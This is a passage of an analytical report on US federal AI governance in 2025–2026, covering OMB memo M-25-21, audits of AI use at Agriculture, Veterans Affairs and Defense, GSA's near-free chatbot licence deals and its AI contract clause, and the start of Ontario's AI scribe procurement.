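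The privacy review went similarly. In February 2025, DHS completed a privacy threshold analysis, a screening form for deciding whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. In the form, DHS acknowledged that the app would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. According to a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups (EPIC, 2025), the form called for a full assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE judged "existing privacy documentation" sufficient. They relied partly on an assessment of an older enforcement database. Such an assessment can cover how the department stores records, but it is a poor substitute for studying what happens when agents scan strangers in the street.

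No inspector general has published an audit of the app. Before the launch, the DHS inspector general warned that the department needed to do more to govern its AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. In February 2026 he wrote to a senator that a planned audit would address some of the senator's questions (Cuffari, 2026). The face recognition audit his office has since summarised publicly concerns the TSA, as Cope and Ladun (2026) describe in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*.

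EconoTimes reports that GAO reviewed the DHS inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information. GAO checked whether DHS had filled in the form, and "in progress" is a permitted answer.

DHS's entry for Mobile Fortify mentions no pilot, so a successful trial probably doesn't explain why the safeguards came late. The government's push for more deportations is a more likely reason for the speed, and M-25-21's one-year grace period made it possible to launch the app before the safeguards were in place. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE also plans to give a face recognition app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so local police who used such an app would have no duties of their own under it.

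### The personnel office's advice on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, supported the narrow reading of "principal basis". It advised agencies that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring data is generally not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact, though agencies can rebut the presumption. OPM's technology chief, Adam Starr, said the advice was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

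OPM accepts that a human signature is not enough, but argues that the output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clarity but told Alder that summaries and recommendations about a candidate could still strongly influence who gets the job.

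OPM's test is reasonable for a small field of candidates but much harder to meet when AI sorts a large one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software ranks them, and a manager independently reviews the top 20 files. The ranking alone eliminated the other 980 applicants, so by OPM's own reasoning the AI was a principal basis for rejecting them. An agency that followed only the memo's general conclusion could skip the impact assessment in this case.

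### The rule after September 2026

M-25-21 still appears to be in force, and OMB has announced no amendment or replacement. The executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.

A new DHS directive on the department's own use of AI took effect in September. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's Chief AI Officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

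Waivers under the DHS directive must be consistent with government-wide policy. M-25-21's requirements for annual certification and a published summary should therefore still apply when DHS waives one of the seven minimum practices. Those requirements don't apply when DHS waives a ban that exists only in its own directive.

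## Audits at three US departments: Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Defense

Most of what agencies reported about the April 2026 deadline was self-attested. That year, auditors examined three large departments and found staff in each using AI before some safeguards existed. They looked for security approvals at Agriculture, ways to catch errors that could hurt patients at Veterans Affairs, and people and rules to apply the department's own principles at Defense.

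### Agriculture: 73 of 82 uses without an ATO

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 report from the inspector general's office at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers the 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. The department had put 73 of them into operation without an authorization to operate (ATO). Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's security database, so only seven uses had both an ATO and the required documents.

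M-25-21's deadlines don't explain this gap, because USDA has required an ATO for every IT system, including suppliers' cloud services, since 2014. However, the inspectors counted uses, but an ATO covers a whole system, so some of the 73 may be functions inside larger software already approved under another name. In March 2026 the department was still exploring how to flag AI in its database. Even so, an official who approved such software before it had any AI could not have considered the AI's risks.

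The inspectors also checked whether the department had identified its high-impact uses. They picked eight uses whose inventory descriptions seemed to meet M-25-21's definition and asked the chief information officer's staff for records of how the staff had classified each one. The staff had not performed or documented the reviews as required.

The inspectors chose the eight by judgement, so the sample can't show what share of the 82 uses is high-impact. It is still a reasonable test of the review process, because an office that has not reviewed its most sensitive-looking tools has probably not reviewed the rest. But the selection relied on the inventory's short descriptions, so it could have missed a risky use with a bland description.

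The inspectors also could not verify that the department's inventory of AI uses was complete or accurate, because the department relied solely on reports from the owners of those uses. It asks for these reports once a year, most recently in September 2025. A tool could be missing from the list if its owner forgot to report it or if staff used it without permission. The true number of uses may therefore be higher than 82, and the number without an ATO higher than 73.

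USDA had met four of the seven M-25-21 requirements that the inspectors checked. It had appointed a Chief AI Officer, written a compliance plan, and published a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a policy on generative AI or applied the minimum practices to high-impact uses. These three unmet requirements were the ones that would have changed how staff run the tools.

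USDA OIG blamed a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". This explanation is plausible, but it nearly restates the finding. The inspectors did not establish who set that priority, or whether anyone knowingly let a tool run without approval. The current administration's push for speed can't explain how these uses began, since all 82 were already in the 2024 inventory.

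USDA OIG does not mention a successful pilot as a cause. Easy availability fits the evidence better, because no control stopped an office from adopting a tool that lacked an authorization to operate (ATO). The inspectors warned of possible data breaches but reported no actual breach and no wrong decision by any system.

### What Agriculture promised

The department agreed with all four recommendations and gave a date for each:

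- By 30 June 2026, a checklist for technology purchases, which the Chief AI Officer or a delegate must approve. It confirms that the AI is in the inventory and that someone has determined its impact.
- By 30 September 2026, a department-wide regulation requiring an impact assessment template for all AI uses.
- By 31 December 2026, a review of IT policies, with drafts of any revisions.
- Also by 31 December 2026, a process for reviewing the ATO when a system gains AI.

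The first two dates have passed, but that alone does not show whether the department met them. To close those recommendations, it must give its chief financial officer's staff copies of the checklist, the template and the published regulation. It has a year from the acceptance of its plans to finish, so it could miss all four dates and still meet the formal deadline.

The checklist should catch new purchases, but it will do less about AI that suppliers add to software the department already owns. The December process is meant to cover those additions. This matters because suppliers often take the lead. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes vendor-driven approaches to acquiring AI from agency-directed ones.

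None of the promises sets a date for authorising the 73 uses or requires the department to switch them off in the meantime. USDA OIG warned that adding security after launch is harder and more expensive than building it in.

### Veterans Affairs: two ways to write a clinical note

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health service for former soldiers. It gives staff two general chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in details of a visit, ask for a note and copy it into the patient's record.

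VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in January that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It also reported that the officials who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the health service's National Center for Patient Safety. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

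The department cannot measure how often clinicians use the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an internal app where staff share prompts, the instructions they type into a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. Staff who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic about the tools than their colleagues, so the sample shows that clinical use happens but not how common it is.

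Over the same period the department was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. (A later section covers Ontario's purchase of similar software.) The Scribe and the chat tools can produce much the same document, yet the department treated them very differently:

| | General chat tools | Ambient AI Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In general use | Pilot |
| Stated purpose | Any office work | Clinical notes |
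| Class under M-25-21 | Not high-impact | High-impact |
| Main safeguards | General training, tips on prompts, and the user's own checking | M-25-21's seven minimum practices |

The pilot had the stronger safeguards here, even though M-25-21 allows agencies to exempt pilots. The inspectors list these safeguards from OMB's memo and the department's own requirements and do not report testing them, so the contrast is better established in the written requirements than in practice.

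The difference most likely arose because the Scribe has a clinical purpose. Officials had to classify the risk of a tool that writes medical notes, and once they rated it high-impact, a list of safeguards applied. They had made a similar decision under the 2024 rules, before the current emphasis on speed. A general chat tool has no single purpose to classify. One of the department's AI leaders told the inspectors that "VAGPT and Copilot Chat are not purpose-built as clinical solutions."

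That is true of the design, but the department knew about the clinical use and supported it. It gave regular presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical documents.

VA leaders also compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the analogy because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool composes new text. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but to find an omission in a drafted note, she has to remember the visit or go back to the transcript.

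The leaders made a better argument when they said they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One cited the guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is close to M-25-21's wording. A team can't test every prompt that thousands of clinicians might type, though it can test a product that does one job. VA OIG replied that M-25-21 also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

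Testing the most common prompts would be a workable compromise, and the inspectors did something similar in their own work. They used Copilot Chat with standard prompts they had already evaluated to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked the output against the originals.

### No reported harm, and no way to report it

The health service's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

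This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. The system had no category for AI, and nothing in a patient's record marks a note as AI-written. If a drafted note left out a drug allergy and the patient then received that drug, a safety manager might well record a medication error without learning that AI had drafted the note. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The centre's AI lead had met with the health service's digital office once about AI.

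To indicate the possible error rate, the inspectors cited a 2025 study in which Elham Asgari and colleagues examined AI-written clinical documents. The study found rates of 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omitted sentences with relevant clinical information. The researchers rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, or roughly seven major inventions and six major omissions per thousand. These figures come from the study's own set-up and may be too high or too low for VA's tools. The department does not centrally evaluate the output of its tools.

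In response to the January warning, the department gave the patient safety centre a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee. The centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise such incidents. The health service accepted the full report's three recommendations, one of them only "in principle", and set April 2027 as the target for all three. VA OIG still listed them as open in July 2026.

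The health service reported that Copilot Chat now had web search, which neither tool had during the review. Copilot Chat gained this feature about a year before the target date for the rules on its clinical use.

VA OIG's findings also show the limits of what Veterans Affairs told FedScoop in April 2026. The department declared full compliance with M-25-21, but the claim covered only the uses it had labelled high-impact. It had not labelled the chat tools high-impact, so the claim could be accurate while clinicians used them without the minimum practices.

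VA OIG does not list a successful trial among the leaders' reasons for offering the chat tools. The tools spread because every employee could easily get them and senior officials preferred fast access.

### Defense: principles without enough people

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, has its own approach to safe AI, called Responsible AI. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six broader commitments ("tenets") in 2021 and broke these down into 64 tasks in 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance and oversees the work, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

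GAO asked ten of these bodies, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks.

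Ten answers can't represent a department that had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and believed the real number was higher, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The answers are also self-reported, and some are ambiguous. For example, an office that has identified no risks may have looked and found none, or may not have looked. However, nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

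Some obstacles were practical. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Adopting AI more slowly would not by itself solve either problem.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a period that covers most of GAO's survey. Officials at four of the department's bodies told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop again.

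CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes adds that a government-wide effort on AI risk management also competed for their time. At least some of the work that displaced the council was therefore also about safeguards, which suggests a shortage of people more than a lack of interest. The responsible division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 remained unfinished.

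GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staffing, and the department accepted both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which were still open in May 2026.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial chatbots, grew quickly over the same months. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, but *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the same number simply as workers who use the portal. The count was almost 1.7 million by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users,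 plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

The most recent figure comes from September, when a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), so roughly two thirds of them used it that week. About half a million are "power users" who rely on it heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

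GAO's survey ended in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it can't show whether the portal lacks safeguards. But it does provide evidence about the office that leads the department's adoption of AI. The number of people using the portal grew about 25-fold in less than a year, while the division that writes guidance on responsible use expected to stay at less than a third of its planned size. A full staff of ten couldn't check the work of 2 million people, but it could give them better rules and tools for checking their own work.

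The department did require a security check before release. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the portal only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok joined at the same time. The approval covers unclassified work. Officials were therefore willing to make staff wait for a popular product when its security was in question. Like an ATO, though, security testing doesn't show whether a tool's answers are right.

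Pressure from senior officials and easy access both drove the growth. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force. The portal was already open by then, so the strategy can only have sped up its spread. One of the portal's main promoters is Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, who has encouraged staff to use it. CDAO, the office that oversees responsible use, has reported to the under secretary since August 2025.

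When Michael described the portal's success in June 2026, it already had 1.5 million users. That success may have encouraged further growth, but it came too late to justify the first million users. GAO's main findings concern weak coordination and too few staff, and include no injury, data breach or wrong decision caused by AI.

### Fewer people to check the output

All three departments rely on employees to catch the software's mistakes, and some now have fewer employees to do it. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI does, was "untenable". He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

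Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges. He would let them work without a person involved only behind a protected buffer network, after an analysis of the agency's networks and with "a really good risk management framework". He believes USDA has such a buffer network. But five months earlier, USDA OIG had found that the department had no updated AI policies, no ATO for most of its AI uses and no documented reviews of the likely high-impact ones. On that evidence, the department did not yet meet his risk management condition.

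This kind of containment also can't replace every human check. A restricted network can stop an agent from reading payroll files or deleting a database. But if an agent with permission to assess a farmer's aid application gets the income wrong, the farmer loses the money even though the agent stayed within its limits. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires human oversight regardless of an agency's staffing. Rojas was one official speaking at a conference, and his remarks are not department policy.

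At Defense, Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025. GAO later found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its workforce cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Without that review, the department may not know whether it has lost the people who could spot an error in a chatbot's draft.

Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. At 200 hours each, they would occupy about 155 people full-time. If AI wrote every draft and proper checking took 50 hours per report, the department would save three quarters of the work but still need about 39 people who knew the programmes well enough to notice a false figure. If it cut all 155 posts because AI could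 write the drafts, Congress would receive unchecked reports.

Staff cuts can therefore speed up the spread of AI and remove a safeguard at the same time, even if no pilot has succeeded. How often this happens is unknown, because none of the three audits measured how much checking had stopped or whether errors had increased.

Other agencies at the conference kept people more closely involved. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping a human in the loop. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said that staff there often proposed more AI experiments than her team could take on, because the team gave each one a lot of support. The team accepts only as many as it has the staff to support.

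## Near-free trial licences for US agencies

At Veterans Affairs and Defense, chatbots spread partly because staff could easily get them. From August 2025, almost any federal agency could get one for a dollar or less in total, however many people worked there. Suppliers agreed to these prices under OneGov, a programme launched that April by the government's central buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA), to negotiate one set of prices for every agency.

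### What the companies offered

OpenAI made the first offer, for ChatGPT Enterprise, which GSA (2025) called a "first-of-its-kind agreement". Agencies had paid $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The agreement let each agency cover all its users for $1 a year. It also included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended it to Congress and the courts, and Google undercut both.

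| Supplier and product | First price per agency | First term | Terms listed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | About one year | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |
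| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 | From November 2025 | $0.25 until March 2027 |

The first terms come mainly from FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026), and the current ones from GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide for agencies. According to the *OneGov Initiative* page of Carahsoft, a reseller, Anthropic's offer also included new models as the company released them, so an agency's tool could gain abilities during the year without a new purchase.

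For most of that year, agencies did not know what they would pay afterwards. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that in August 2026, weeks before the OpenAI and Anthropic deals ended, GSA had not announced a plan to renew them. OpenAI's replacement deal took effect on 1 October and runs for 27 months. It charges for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with no platform fee or minimum order. Google's customers must switch to per-user pricing when their promotion ends. GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

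### From one dollar to dependence

At the old price, ChatGPT Enterprise would have cost the 20,000-person benefits office $3.82 million a year. Somebody would have had to justify that sum, compare rival products and explain why every employee needed a licence. At $1, there is no budgetary reason to ask for any of this. The office still needs an ATO, and M-25-21 still applies, since neither depends on price, but its finance, legal and technical staff have lost an occasion to examine the tool together.

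The $1 offers also harm competition, because a company that charges a normal price can't match them. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to agencies, filed a protest with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*), but the offers continued.

The number of users can then grow quickly. GSA advises agencies to start with a small group, but under a flat fee 50 users cost as much as 20,000. The introductory offers had a time limit but no cap on users, so an agency could skip the pilot and give the tool to everyone at once. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer may use them regularly. OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local governments.

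Some security reviews came later than the offers. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, approved ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government only around the turn of the year, and at its lowest level. GSA's guide allows products that are still under FedRAMP review. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that FedRAMP itself was an early target of DOGE's cuts, and that the companies under review pay the assessors who check their security.

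Agencies also find it harder to leave a product the longer they use it. Staff in the benefits office save their best prompts, build templates around one chatbot and forget how they used to organise the work. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that suppliers wanted agencies to build "infrastructure and workflows" on their products so that the agencies would be locked in when the price rose. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. She thinks the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that habit has much the same effect.

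Dependence on a supplier weakens an agency's safeguards as well as its budget. Before the first order, the benefits office can refuse to buy unless the supplier provides usage logs and lets the office test new models. After a year, the supplier knows that 20,000 people would object to losing the tool. Tillipman therefore advised agencies to secure their terms during the promotion, because their leverage "will not survive renewal".

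This account rests mostly on expert judgement, because nobody has published what it would cost an agency to leave one of these tools. The first renewals were milder than Horton feared; he had imagined $1 a year turning into "a million dollars a minute". Agencies can choose between several suppliers on GSA's list, which limits what each can charge. But a percentage discount does not cap the bill, which still depends on the supplier's list price and how much staff use the tool.

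Usage pricing restores one limit on expansion, because each active user now adds to the bill. But it limits only spending, so an office with a large budget can still give the tool to everyone without deciding who is responsible for its errors.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The government had accepted a similar offer before. In 2021, after a series of foreign cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, which interviewed eight former Microsoft employees, found that the company also gave agencies up to a year of free security features from its G5 licence. G5 cost nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many federal employees had, and agencies had resisted buying it for years.

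Fewer agencies than Microsoft expected had taken up its earlier free trial of a single auditing tool, so this time it sent consultants to install the software and train staff. Former salespeople said this would make the upgrades "sticky", and that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer went on to pay for G5 in 2022 and 2023. Salespeople also encouraged agencies to save money by dropping rival security products, which made it harder to switch back.

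Microsoft rejects this account of its motives. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said the company's "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration. He said agencies had no obligation to buy, could use other suppliers, and kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said that it had tested several suppliers' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security.

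Some procurement lawyers told ProPublica that the offer sidestepped or even broke the rules on competition and gifts. Microsoft said it had complied with the law. It first said the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns, but withdrew that claim after Tim Wu, then a presidential adviser, said he had approved nothing. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an investigation, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024).

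Most of ProPublica's sources are anonymous, and one who is named, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor. Both explanations fit the military customers' decision to stay, since people keep software because they like it or because it is hard to remove. The case is good evidence that a free year can lead to a lasting purchase, but it doesn't show that free products arrive without safeguards, because the upgrades were themselves security measures.

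Microsoft needed consultants because its security software was hard to install, whereas an employee can start using a chatbot in minutes. A low price alone may therefore do more to spread chatbots than it would have done for the security software.

### The case for cheap trials

Without a $1 offer, agencies often face a very slow purchase. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and by then the product is no longer new. In GSA's announcement of the new OpenAI agreement, Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said agencies had wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". A year at $1 lets an agency find out whether a tool is useful while risking only some staff time and very little money. If the tool is useful, the agency can negotiate using figures on how much its staff use it.

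Cheap licences may also draw staff away from unapproved tools. In a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. An employee who pastes a claimant's file into a private account puts it beyond the agency's control, whereas an official account can at least have agreed data terms and logs. But without an earlier figure, it is unclear from the survey whether OneGov reduced the use of unapproved tools.

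GSA justifies the AI agreements mainly by the money saved. It credits them with about $1.4 billion of OneGov's $1.68 billion in savings and says they gave roughly 3.5 million employees access. That is about $400 per employee, twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT Enterprise, so the total probably counts several products for many people. The saving is real only if agencies would otherwise have bought all those licences. GSA officials told GAO that they chose usage-based pricing for USAi, their platform for trying several companies' models, because they did not expect most employees to use it much.

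The argument from learning is stronger, but agencies have to record what they learn.

### GAO's study of AI purchasing

GAO found in an April 2026 study that agencies were not doing this systematically. The study covered GSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. At all of them except Commerce, GAO examined AI purchases in depth. These 13 purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The sample predates the $1 offers, which GAO looked at only briefly, and is too small to represent the whole government.

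GAO found that the faster ways of buying AI often gave agencies less control. When a supplier offers a tool the agency did not request, the agency gets new features sooner but may have no contract terms covering AI. It then risks unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. GSA got one of its chatbots this way, as an extra in maintenance software.

Using an existing contract also saves time. The disaster agency FEMA bought an AI tool that helps communities plan for hazards this way, because it would have missed its deadlines with a new contract. As a result, it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. A OneGov order likewise relies on terms that GSA has already negotiated. Agreements outside the normal purchasing rules can attract companies that rarely work for the government, but they provide less transparency and accountability. A contract written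 for one agency's needs avoids some of these problems but takes longer.

Officials at all five agencies described the same six difficulties:

- They had too few technical experts.
- They struggled to secure rights over data. FEMA could not share one model's damage assessments with state partners because it had not bought the right to do so.
- Purchasing took too long for a technology that changes so quickly.
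- They found it hard to define what they needed. The managers of Maven, a military system that analyses imagery, could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries because the early contracts did not spell out the requirements.
- They were unsure how to test AI before and after buying it.
- They could not predict costs. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million for the fleet.

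None of the four agencies with purchases in the sample systematically collected lessons from them. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting suicide risk because the improvement it offered did not justify its cost. The department recorded no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a damage assessment model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem. The agency later kept the supplier for another year.

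GAO recommended that each of these four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and send them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The repository would help the next buyer write a better contract, but it would not stop an agency from adding users in the meantime.

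Maven's managers eventually took a more careful approach, giving several suppliers small contracts and testing their products before making a larger commitment. A $1 offer for a whole agency makes testing just as cheap, but without the limit that a small contract puts on the size of the test.

### The contract clause of October 2026

GSA's standard contract clause for AI took effect on 19 October 2026, more than 14 months after the first $1 offer. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's purchasing regulation that applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, says the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. That includes office software with built-in AI, but not tools a contractor uses only internally.

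The clause overrides a supplier's own terms of service, which matters because staff often accept such terms with a click. Its main requirements concern three subjects:

- **Data.** Companies that provide hosting or support may access government data only as far as the contract requires. The protection extends to records that show how the government uses the tool, since a list of a fraud team's questions could reveal whom it is investigating.
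- **Disclosure.** The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that makes the model notably more biased, less accurate or less restricted by its guardrails.
- **Supplier duties.** The main contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, pass the relevant duties on to them and document its compliance. Subcontractors' own attestations count as part of the evidence (the section on Ontario's purchase of medical note-taking software examines self-attestation).

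The government may also run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time.

GSA changed the clause considerably after public comment. The March draft could have made suppliers pay to remove a system that violated "unbiased AI principles", according to MeriTalk. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that this draft would make AI less safe by requiring systems to answer regardless of the risks. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June version extended duties through the whole supply chain, even to developers with no direct part in the main contract. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected.

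*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that duties in the final text apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. GSA also capped a supplier's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order and replaced most of the language on ideology with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy.

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that reactions were mostly favourable. Anex-Ries called the final version a significant improvement, and Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the ideological language with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more cautious. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and she said she didn't know exactly what that meant. The Alliance for Digital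 Innovation, an industry group, thought some provisions could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

The clause lets agencies test the model or suspend its use as a means of containment, but it doesn't require them to do either, or make expansion depend on any safeguard. It sets no limit on users and doesn't require an agency to test the model before a rollout or name an official responsible for the tool.

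The reporting deadline is also long for a tool with many users. If the office's 20,000 staff each send ten letters a day, they send a million in five working days. If an update doubled the rate of wrong appeal deadlines from one letter in a thousand to two, an extra 1,000 claimants could receive the wrong date before the supplier had to report the change.

The clause came after some tools were already in wide use, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. It is more useful in new contracts, because the agency has the right to test and suspend the model from the first day. An agency could use that right to withhold further licences until the model passes its tests, but it would have to set that condition itself.

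## Ontario's purchase of medical note-taking software

US agencies could order a chatbot for a dollar without first testing it on their work. Ontario took more care when it bought AI scribes, the kind of note-drafting software that Veterans Affairs was piloting. The province first ran a trial with family doctors, and medical staff then examined sample notes from the bidding companies. They found errors in the notes from all 20 suppliers that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, went on to approve in April 2025.

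### The 2024 trial

Ontario's Ministry of Health wanted family doctors and nurse practitioners to spend less time on paperwork, so it asked OntarioMD, an organisation that helps clinicians use digital tools, to lead a trial of AI note-taking software. Researchers at Women's College Hospital evaluated the trial. According to the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024), nearly 1,000 clinicians were interested. The organisers enrolled 162 who resembled the province's primary care workforce and randomly assigned each one of three products. The main results cover 152 clinicians, who used the software in 17,415 consultations between March and July 2024.

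On average, these clinicians reported 14.3 hours of administrative work a week before the trial and 11.0 hours with a scribe, a drop of 23%. In a separate laboratory test, nine clinicians saw simulated patients, and the time they spent on documentation fell by 69.5%, from 329 seconds per visit to 100. The researchers counted typing, writing and pasting as documentation but did not list reading the draft, so the result may leave out some of the time needed to check it.

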